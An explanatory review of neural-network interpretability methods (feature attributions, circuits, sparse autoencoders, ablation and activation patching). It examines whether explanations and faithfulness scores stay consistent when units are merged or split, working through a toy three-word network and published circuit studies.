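# Faithfulness and robustness of interpretability methods under changes of resolution

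## Explanations of neural networks and the units they are stated in

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers design the training process that sets the numbers in that arithmetic, but nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover these rules. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast interpretability, which aims to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, with merely watching the model's outputs.

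An explanation of a neural network refers to parts of the input, such as pixels or words, or to components of the network itself. The smallest part an explanation refers to is its unit, and the fineness of its units is its resolution, which many authors call granularity. An explanation in pixels and one in larger regions may disagree about the same decision. Researchers also want explanations to be robust, meaning that they stay about the same under changes that should not matter, such as a small change to the input or a fresh run of the procedure that produced them.

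A very small network is enough to fix the vocabulary. Consider a model that reads a short text and outputs 1 only if the words "New", "York" and "marathon" all occur in it. Otherwise it outputs 0. Three inputs, n, y and m, each equal 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first layer computes two numbers:

a = max(0, n + y − 1)

b = max(0, m)

The second layer computes the output:

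output = max(0, a + b − 1)

The numbers a and b are activations, which the network computes afresh for every input. The multipliers (all 1 here) and the constants (−1 and 0) are its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. In this network, a detects "New York" and b detects "marathon". The example is artificial, but no word affects the output unless the other two are present, and this property also complicates explanations of real models.

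The language models behind current chatbots are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Every layer then adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within the layers, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. The hidden activations inside an MLP are its neurons. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream after any layer as the starting values plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one component's contribution and look at what remains.

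### Attributions, circuits and learned features

A feature attribution gives each unit of the input a number for how much it contributed to a particular output, so the explanation for an input with d units is a list of d numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes such an explanation as one that "distributes credit (or blame)" for the prediction. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each unit in turn and records how far the output falls. On the text "New York marathon", it gives every word a score of 1, because deleting any of them takes the toy model's output from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 3, although the output is only 1. Shapley values avoid this defect by averaging each unit's contribution over all the orders in which the units can be added.

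Other methods use gradients. A saliency map shows how fast the score of a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering of units and 0 would mean no relation). Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

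A circuit is an attempt to describe the computation inside a network, which attributions leave out. In a graph of that computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. In an early example from 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, the model should predict C. One head writes information about each token into the position after it. A later head uses this information to find what followed B the last time, and so predicts C. According to Barez and colleagues, larger models continue repeated sequences on the same principle, but by more complicated means.

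The nodes of a circuit can differ in size. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". It consists of one attention head, which has many internal channels, and one neuron.

Learned features are a response to a difficulty with neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for directions instead: fixed patterns across all the activations at some point in the network, each of which may stand for one concept. (The word "feature" is unlucky here. In "feature attribution" it means a part of the input; a learned feature is a pattern inside the model.)

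The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation list x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly the feature is active, c is a constant list, and F is the dictionary size. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the feature activations, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. One of their features responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text.

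### Units that the model does not dictate

In each of these cases someone has to choose the units. A colour pixel, the seemingly natural unit for images, is already three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so even a pixel-level map needs a rule for merging them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the original saliency maps of 2013 kept the largest of the three gradients, whereas a later method, SmoothGrad, added up their absolute values. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read scanned documents, uses coarser units, grouping pixels into patches on the ground that people find patches easier to interpret.

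Text poses the same problem because models process tokens rather than the words people think in. In one example from *DePass* (2025), the tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia", which may scatter the attribution scores across the pieces. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, encountered this problem with medical notes, where tokenizers tend to split a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 into several parts. The audited models used three incompatible vocabularies, so Delaunay scored whole words throughout to compare them.

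There is also more than one way to convert token scores into word scores after computing them. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens. *DocXEval* scales the scores of larger groups down in proportion to their size, so that a group does not look important merely because it has many members. If one word has two tokens that score 0.3 each and another has one token that scores 0.4, addition ranks the two-token word higher (0.6 to 0.4), while the size correction ranks it lower (0.3 to 0.4).

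Explanations of a network's internals can be stated in terms of whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or the edges between components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, offers a coarse setting with one score for each attention head or MLP and a fine setting with one score for each neuron and each channel of a head. At the fine setting, the user must still choose whether to read the MLP at its output or at its hidden layer, which typically has four times as many units.

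Explanations stated in smaller units are not always more informative. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to rank the 250,880 MLP neurons of a language model by their importance for its written reasoning. Switching off a single neuron had a median effect of 0.000024, while a sham change the size of a rounding error could produce an effect of 0.0001. Rankings from two halves of the data agreed at 0.059, which is close to chance. Attention heads were large enough to measure individually. For that model and that question, an explanation stated in single neurons would be mostly noise.

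With learned features, the analyst sets the resolution by choosing the dictionary size. Nothing in a model specifies whether its activations contain 1,000 features or 100,000. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of a model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65 per cent in the largest. A concept with one feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one.

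Explanations could use the parts that engineers built into the architecture, and there is some support for this. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how Voita and colleagues (2019) sorted the attention heads of a translation model into those that attend to neighbouring tokens, those that follow syntax and those that pick out rare words. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these parts are not a network's natural units. Heads are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers. They list how to carve a network "at its joints" as an open problem, and they do not think sparse autoencoders have solved it.

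### Ablation and activation patching

Most tests of an explanation change something inside the network and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with a neutral value, often zero. For the input "New York marathon", setting a to zero changes the toy model's output from 1 to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The effect of the ablation is the normal output minus the output after ablation, here 1. The replacement can also be the part's average activation over many inputs or its activation on another input, and this choice can change the result.

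Activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so any change in the answer has to do with the landmark. Zeroing the same activation could also disturb what it encodes about the language or the request for a location.

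In the toy model one can follow every number. The texts are "New York marathon", which yields 1, and "Boston hotel", which yields 0.

| Text | Activation replaced | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York marathon | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boston hotel | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New York marathon | a, from "Boston hotel" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New York marathon | b, from "Boston hotel" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston hotel | a, from "New York marathon" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
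| Boston hotel | b, from "New York marathon" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boston hotel | both, from "New York marathon" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching from the text that fails into the text that works shows that a and b are each necessary, because replacing either one loses the output. Patching the other way tests what is sufficient to restore the output, and neither a nor b is sufficient alone. Someone who ran only this second experiment, one activation at a time, would conclude that neither matters. If the model needed only one of its two detectors, the second experiment would show that either is sufficient, and the first would find nothing. Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when another head fails, and cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

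The result also depends on the pair of texts. If "Boston hotel" is replaced with "Boston marathon", b is 1 in both runs, so patching a alone now restores the output. Patching finds only the parts that respond differently to the two inputs. The result depends on the units too. If the first layer is patched as a single block, that block is both necessary and sufficient, although neither of the activations it contains is both.

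### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

These tests are needed because a convincing explanation may be wrong. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a human reader, and faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Suppose someone explains the toy model's output on "New York marathon" by highlighting "marathon" alone. A reader may well find this plausible, since the text is about a race, but it is not faithful, because the model outputs 0 for "Boston marathon".

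It is easy to make the same mistake with attribution maps for images. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, tends to highlight the object that a person would look at. Mucsányi and colleagues call it confirmation bias to treat this as evidence that the method is sound. They also describe a case where the method must go wrong. It multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the blank image, so if the blank image is black, the black pixels of a black camera always score zero, even though they very likely helped the model recognise the camera. Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found in 2018 that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. This is more damaging, because a map that hardly depends on the weights cannot describe what the weights compute, even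 if it outlines the object neatly.

### Changes of input, procedure and resolution

An explanation that passes a test once may still fail when something changes, and the kind of change matters. Kindermans and colleagues found that some attribution methods respond to transformations of the input that have no effect on the model, so the explanation changes even though what it explains does not.

A change of procedure means repeating the analysis on the same model and input, perhaps with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder on the same data with different seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur, though frequent and clear features tend to be stable. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also identifies the seed as one source of bias in feature attributions.

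A change of resolution keeps all of this fixed and merges or splits the units. In the toy model, leave-one-out gives "New", "York" and "marathon" a score of 1 each. Adding the first two scores gives "New York" a 2, twice the score of "marathon". But deleting "New York" as a single unit lowers the output by only 1, the same as deleting "marathon". Both calculations are correct, and one cannot tell from the network's weights whether "New York" mattered twice as much as "marathon" or just as much.

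## The argument that an explanation should survive a change of units

"New York" scores 2 by one calculation and 1 by the other, although the model and the text are the same. Whether this is a fault in the scores depends on an argument with three premises:

1. An explanation is a claim about the model.
2. The analyst chooses the units, and several choices are equally allowable.
3. If a conclusion changes when the analyst makes another allowable choice, it is partly about the choice.

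It follows that a conclusion about the model alone should survive a change of units.

This reasoning goes back at least to Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which calls a thing robust if it stays the same across independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. For example, people take a table to be real because they find its edges in the same place by sight and by touch. Robustness distinguishes the object from what Wimsatt calls "artifacts of perspective", which depend on one way of observing.

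When two methods disagree, Wimsatt's procedure requires the investigator to explain why, and the investigator may learn something about the object or the instruments. The two scores for "New York" would be equal if each word contributed separately to the toy model's output. They differ because the words interact, which is a fact about the model.

### Explanations that aim only to be useful

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanations are claims about the model. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Checking for "York marathon" and then for "New" could reproduce the toy model's outputs, so an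 explanation with those steps would be behaviourally faithful. But its steps would not match the model's activations, because the network combines "New" with "York".

Some explanations have a more modest aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast their target with "epistemic" explanations, which may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real as long as they help someone predict or understand. Suppose every marathon mentioned in an archivist's articles is the New York one. The rule "the model detects 'marathon'" works well for those articles, and it need not hold in other units. But if the archivist uses the rule to predict the model's output on "Boston marathon", it becomes a claim about the model, and that claim is false.

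The right level of detail also depends on what people want to do with an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A rough account may be enough for steering a model but far too rough for guaranteeing its safety. This does not undermine the premise, because the answer still depends on the network even though the purpose determines which question to ask and how precise the answer must be.

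### Whether some units are privileged

If one set of units were the right one, explanations in those units would be better than explanations in any others, and disagreement between them would not matter. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) offers a mathematical way to find such units. One of its examples is a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, with eight states. From any of the first seven, the chain jumps to one of those seven at random. Once in the eighth, it stays there.

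Hoel's measure, effective information, is the number of bits that the present state gives about the next one when an experimenter sets the system to every state equally often. Starting in one of the first seven states rules out only the eighth, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Starting in the eighth settles the next state completely, which is worth log₂(8) = 3 bits. The average is

(7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

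Hoel's paper gives the chain's effective information as 0.55 bits. Merging the first seven states leaves two states, each of which always follows itself, and raises effective information to 1 bit. By this measure the coarse description is better than the fine one, and a search through all possible mergers would find the best units.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the measure can favour bad mergers. In another of Hoel's examples, the first seven states have different effects, yet merging them gives the highest score, 1 bit instead of 0.81. It is then unclear what it means to put the system into the merged state. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to total cholesterol, where the effect of raising the total depends on whether HDL or LDL rises, if the two have opposite effects on heart disease. Hoel averages over the merged states with equal weights, which they consider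 ad hoc. The weights also affect the main result, since *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports the advantage of coarse scales under many measures, but not for overall effective information when states are weighted by their observed frequencies.

Hoel has since given up the idea of a single best scale. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), a system has a set of scales that contribute to its causal workings. Most groupings, such as a random grouping of a computer's logic gates, still don't contribute, and Hoel discards any that are inconsistent with the finer dynamics.

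Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that training leaves a neural network with a finest level at which it has learned any structure. They argue that a good tool should work at that level or a coarser one, but they do not expect one canonical way of coarsening a network. For instance, when a "scientist" feature splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger sparse autoencoder, it is not obvious which level the model itself uses.

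Even with complete knowledge of a system, we may still have to choose which variables to describe it with. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four binary inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We can also describe the circuit by replacing B₂ with a variable D, which is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. This loses no information, because B₁ and D together determine B₂.

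Changing B₁ always flips the output if B₂ stays fixed, but never does if D stays fixed, because the output is a copy of D. Someone who had built the circuit might call the first description the real one because a wire carries B₂, but learned features have no such wires. So the premise holds in a weaker form, in which most groupings are bad but more than one may be good.

### Different levels and different questions

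The argument's premise is that if a conclusion changes with the units, it is partly about the choice of units. A harder objection to this premise is that explanations at different levels may answer different questions, in which case they can differ without conflicting.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, discusses a pigeon that pecks only at red targets, whatever their shade. When it pecks at a scarlet target, the scarlet colour caused the peck, since the bird would not have pecked at a blue target. But citing the red colour is more informative, because this also covers maroon targets. Woodward generalises the point with the notion of conditional irrelevance. Suppose coarse variables X and fine variables Y both make a difference to an outcome E. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if, with X held fixed, changes in Y that are compatible with X make no further difference to E. An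 explanation of E in terms of X is then no worse than one in terms of Y.

The activation a in the toy model works like the colour red. If a is 0, the output is the same whether "New", "York" or both are missing.

Conditional irrelevance is relative to an outcome. If the pigeon pecked faster at scarlet than at maroon, the shade would be relevant to explaining its speed. The two scores for "New York" also measure different things, the effect of deleting the whole name and the effect of deleting its words separately, so they do not contradict each other. The conclusion that "New York" mattered twice as much as "marathon" does not survive a change of units, because it depends on the decision to add the scores of its two words.

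So the premise needs a qualification, because one has to state both questions in full before treating a difference as a conflict. But this lets any set of scores count as correct if it means only "the scores that this method gives in these units". A change of units could not refute such a claim, but the claim would also be no use for predicting anything in other units. For an explanation to be informative about the model, the levels have to be connected in some way.

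Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that Woodward's approach can justify coarse explanations. Franklin-Hall argues that they are always poorer by Woodward's standards, because they leave out features on which the outcome depends. Woodward replies that the outcome may not depend on those features once the coarse variables are fixed. The large-scale behaviour of a gas depends on variables such as temperature and volume, and given these, the exact positions of the molecules matter only in rare arrangements. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for such partial irrelevance, in which the coarse facts make some fine details irrelevant but not others.

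### Same answer, translation and bounded error

The connection between levels can be more or less strict. Under the same-answer requirement, an explanation must lead to the same conclusion at every allowable resolution. This is reasonable for yes-or-no conclusions about dependence. Suppose one auditor changes the postcode on a loan application one digit at a time, sees no effect, and concludes that the lending model ignores postcodes. A second auditor replaces the whole postcode, and the decision changes. The first auditor's conclusion is wrong because the digits have a joint effect, and the difference in units does not excuse the error.

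The requirement is too strict for numerical scores. An explanation that scores phrases has no score for "York", so it cannot reproduce the scores from an explanation that scores words. The requirement would also rule out both descriptions of the four-input circuit, although each is exactly right.

The translation requirement is that a stated rule must derive one description from another, such as the coarse explanation from the fine one. This works well for the circuit. B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and D are equal, so changing B₁ with D held fixed means changing B₁ and B₂ together, which leaves the output unchanged. The answers that seemed opposite therefore agree. Geiger and colleagues make this precise for interventions by requiring that intervening and then translating give the same result as translating and then intervening.

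Leave-one-out scores fail this requirement. Compare the toy model with a second model:

output = n + y + m − 2

The second model also outputs 1 on "New York marathon", and its output drops to 0 if any one word is missing. Leave-one-out therefore gives the same scores as before, 1 for each word. But deleting "New York" lowers the second model's output by 2, to −1, whereas it lowers the original model's output by only 1. No rule that uses only the three scores can predict the effect of this deletion correctly for both models. The outputs for all eight combinations of words would be enough, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional word.

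Requiring an explanation to translate from one set of units to another can be too demanding. Woodward points out that even if fundamental physics determines the stock market in principle, nobody can produce the derivation, and economists work without it. The requirement can also be too easy to meet if any translation rule is allowed. Early accounts of physical computation required little more than some mapping between a system's states and those of the computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of arguments convinced many philosophers that this made it trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation, because the mapping could supply all of the computation's structure.

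The bounded-error requirement allows the coarse explanation to be slightly wrong. Let f(x) be the behaviour of interest on input x. The requirement is that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for any two inputs x and x′ with the same coarse description, where ε is the stated limit. If the coarse description of a text records only whether "marathon" occurs, ε for the toy model is 1, the full range of the output, so the description is useless. If it also records whether "New York" is complete, ε is 0.

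Such a bound is reasonable when someone needs a result only to a certain accuracy. Woodward cites the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff on a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow while leaving out most of the molecular detail. They remark that if large-scale behavior depended on all such detail, one would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Greenspan and colleagues hope to use methods from statistical physics to obtain similar guarantees for neural networks.

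The requirement is too weak for claims about mechanism. Suppose the coarse description records whether "York marathon" is complete and whether "New" is present. Then ε is again 0, although the network does not pair the words this way. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either description, but someone who wants to edit the activation a needs the one that matches the network's pairing. It also matters that the bound covers every input. If a coarse description is wrong by 1 on one input in a million and exact on the rest, its average error is 0.000001, but that one input may be the one safety auditors are looking for.

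The order of strictness is only approximate. A coarse explanation can satisfy the translation requirement and still have a large error, because a clearly stated rule can discard everything of interest.

### Explanations that never change

An explanation can easily survive a change of units without containing any information about the model. For example, a method could always divide the output equally among the words. On "New York marathon" it would give each word ⅓ and the phrase "New York" ⅔, and the scores would add up correctly however the words were grouped. But it would give the same scores for a model that responds to "marathon" alone. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, make the general point that merging all the states of a system into one satisfies any theory that requires only consistency between levels. They argue that a coarse description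 should also improve on the fine one in some specified respect. Coarsening does not guarantee an improvement. Reducing a network of 450 nodes to 9 communities raises all three of their measures of cohesion in one example and lowers all three in another.

Wimsatt discusses discriminant validity, a safeguard that Campbell and Fiske introduced in psychology in 1959. Agreement between tests is weak evidence if the tests would have agreed whatever they were measuring. For interpretability, this means an explanation should stay the same when only the units change, and should change when the model computes something else. The equal-shares method fails the second requirement, as do attribution maps that hardly change when a network's weights change.

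An explanation can also become so general that it covers every case but gives almost no information about any of them. In Franklin-Hall's example, tickling the pigeon, feeding it or stimulating its brain also makes it peck, and the explanation lumps these causes and the red target into one. Woodward answers that lumping hides differences that an experiment would reveal. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red targets but not to tickling, and an explanation with a single lumped cause cannot represent this.

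Agreement may also come from a shared mistake. If three independent methods each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If they share the same flaw, that chance may still be one in ten. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a variety of mathematical models, and almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade found a strong effect in experiments with flour beetles and re-examined twelve of the models. Every one made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the models against group selection. Philosophers still debate what sort of diversity makes agreement informative. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) notes that Bayesian accounts have typically appealed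 to probabilistic independence.

Explanations of one model at two resolutions are seldom independent in this sense, because the same method usually produces both. For example, integrated gradients can give the pixels of a black camera scores of zero. Summing those scores over patches, or over the whole camera, still gives zero, so the explanation is the same at every resolution and very likely wrong at all of them.

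## Faithfulness and its dependence on how parts are removed

An explanation that gives a black camera a score of zero at every resolution is perfectly consistent, so only a comparison with the model can expose its error. An exact definition of faithfulness needs a set of inputs, a measure m of the behaviour in question, and a way to run the explanation as if it were a model. An explanation E is faithful to the outputs of a model M if

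|m(E, x) − m(M, x)|

is small over the inputs x, usually on average. It is faithful to the mechanism if the difference also stays small when someone makes the same change to corresponding parts of both, such as switching off the "New York" detector in each.

### The same outputs by a different route

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It therefore stands in for a step of the computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how such a substitute can go wrong. The model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

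yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these terms. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5 per cent of the training data, and the transcoder devoted a feature to it:

p · max(0, λ(p·x) − b)

This feature responds to p as a whole and outputs p, which is the right answer because p contains no negative numbers. Training penalises active features, so one feature for p incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones. But the model does not treat p specially. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the feature turns p into exactly p, but if the first number in p falls to 0.5, the feature on its own outputs 0.5 in all three places, whereas the model outputs 0.5, 1 and 1.

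Olah removed the memorised feature by also penalising differences between the two networks' derivatives, which describe how their outputs respond to small changes in input. This slightly distorted some other features, and Olah stresses that the results are preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a toy model of logical operations. Transcoders that span several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the model's behaviour.

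### Tests for feature attributions

The usual tests of an attribution remove the units that it ranks highest, or keep only those. Let S be the top-ranked units of an input x, and let f be the model's output. Two common scores are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Highlighting only "marathon" in "New York marathon" gives the toy model a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible, because the output vanishes without that word. But sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible, because "marathon" alone produces no output, which shows that the highlighting leaves out something the model needs.

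With deletion and insertion curves, the tester does not have to choose how many units to put in S. For a deletion curve, the tester removes units one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plots the output. A steeper fall, and so a smaller area under the curve, counts as better. For an insertion curve, the tester adds the units to an empty input in the same order, and a larger area counts as better. In the toy model, the deletion curve is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the insertion curve is 0, 0, 0, 1 for any order of the three words. When an output requires every unit, these curves are the same for good and bad rankings. A related measure, infidelity, compares the scores with the effects of random perturbations.

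Pixels removed from an image must be replaced with something. If a tester paints them black, deleting the camera's black pixels changes nothing, so the test confirms the zero scores that integrated gradients gives them. Both the method and the test are wrong here because both use black to represent a missing pixel.

### Tests for circuits

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its parts and ablate everything else. Let m(C) be the resulting performance, m(M) that of the full model, and m(∅) that of the model with every part ablated. Then

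recovered performance = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing.

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes a sentence that introduces two people, say Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by F, the average difference between the logits of the two names, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before computing probabilities. F was 3.56 for the full model. A circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of this, achieving 87 per cent of the model's performance.

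Such a score can miss half of a mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is faithful by this test, although the model uses both. They therefore added two criteria. A circuit C is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every subset K of its parts. In the example, removing the one known circuit leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model carries on with the other. C is minimal if for every part v there is some K for which

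|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large, so that v matters at least when certain other parts are missing.

The IOI circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. A smaller circuit had a better faithfulness score than the 26-head IOI circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model, but it was a worse explanation, and random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

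*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness more simply, as the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself, on the same scale as recovered performance. A perfect circuit then has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

### Backup heads

Three heads in the IOI circuit, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Of the eight strongest backups, four had closely resembled name movers before the knockout, but one seems to have been tracking the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

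A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part does little in the intact model. Path patching, the method used to find the name movers, avoids this problem by replacing one head's contribution while holding all other heads at their normal values, so that no backup head can respond. It measures only the head's direct effect on whatever receives its output.

Redundancy can also make a circuit look more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how language models adapt to low-resource languages, compared a proposed circuit in a Llama model with another set of heads. With everything else set to zero, the comparison set preserved more of the model's accuracy on several languages than the circuit did. But knocking out the comparison set did much less damage than knocking out the circuit. A claim that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour therefore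 needs both experiments, keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

All these tests depend on what replaces the removed activations. The tester runs the model on a text, overwrites every activation outside the circuit, lets the remaining parts compute as usual, and records the output. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros, mean ablation with their averages over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation (also called activation patching) with their values from another text.

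Suppose someone claims that the activation a, which detects "New York", is the whole circuit of the toy model. To test this on "New York marathon", they keep a at 1 and replace b, the "marathon" detector.

| Replacement for b | Value of b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over texts, half of which mention a marathon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean over texts that all mention a marathon | 1 | 1 |
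| Value from "Boston hotel" | 0 | 0 |
| Value from "Boston marathon" | 1 | 1 |

The circuit's faithfulness score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how the other parts of the model are removed. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to recognise the whole phrase, which it cannot do. If the removed parts instead take their values from marathon texts, the model still has the information that the text is about a marathon, and the circuit only has to recognise New York. Both scores are correct, but they measure different tasks.

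Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of a network may rely on the average activation as a constant. It also gave them noisy results. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Averages over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

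Even when both methods use the same texts, resample ablation pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer because it uses activations from a single sentence, while mean ablation averages over many names and so does not push the model towards any one of them.

### How far the scores of published circuits moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter. They list six:

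- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate whole components (nodes), single connections between them (edges) or entire paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at those that the circuit leaves out;
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits.

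The first was the IOI circuit, which had been specified as a set of edges but tested by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes leaves intact many connections that are not in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose from 87 per cent to nearly 150 per cent, according to a companion post with the same title. This is a worse match to the model, because the circuit now gave the right name a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the model does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, most clearly for nodes, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

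The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the model gave the two names nearly equal logits, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. But scores also varied widely within the middle half of the sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual inputs. The average therefore can't show whether the circuit meets the bounded-error requirement, which covers every input.

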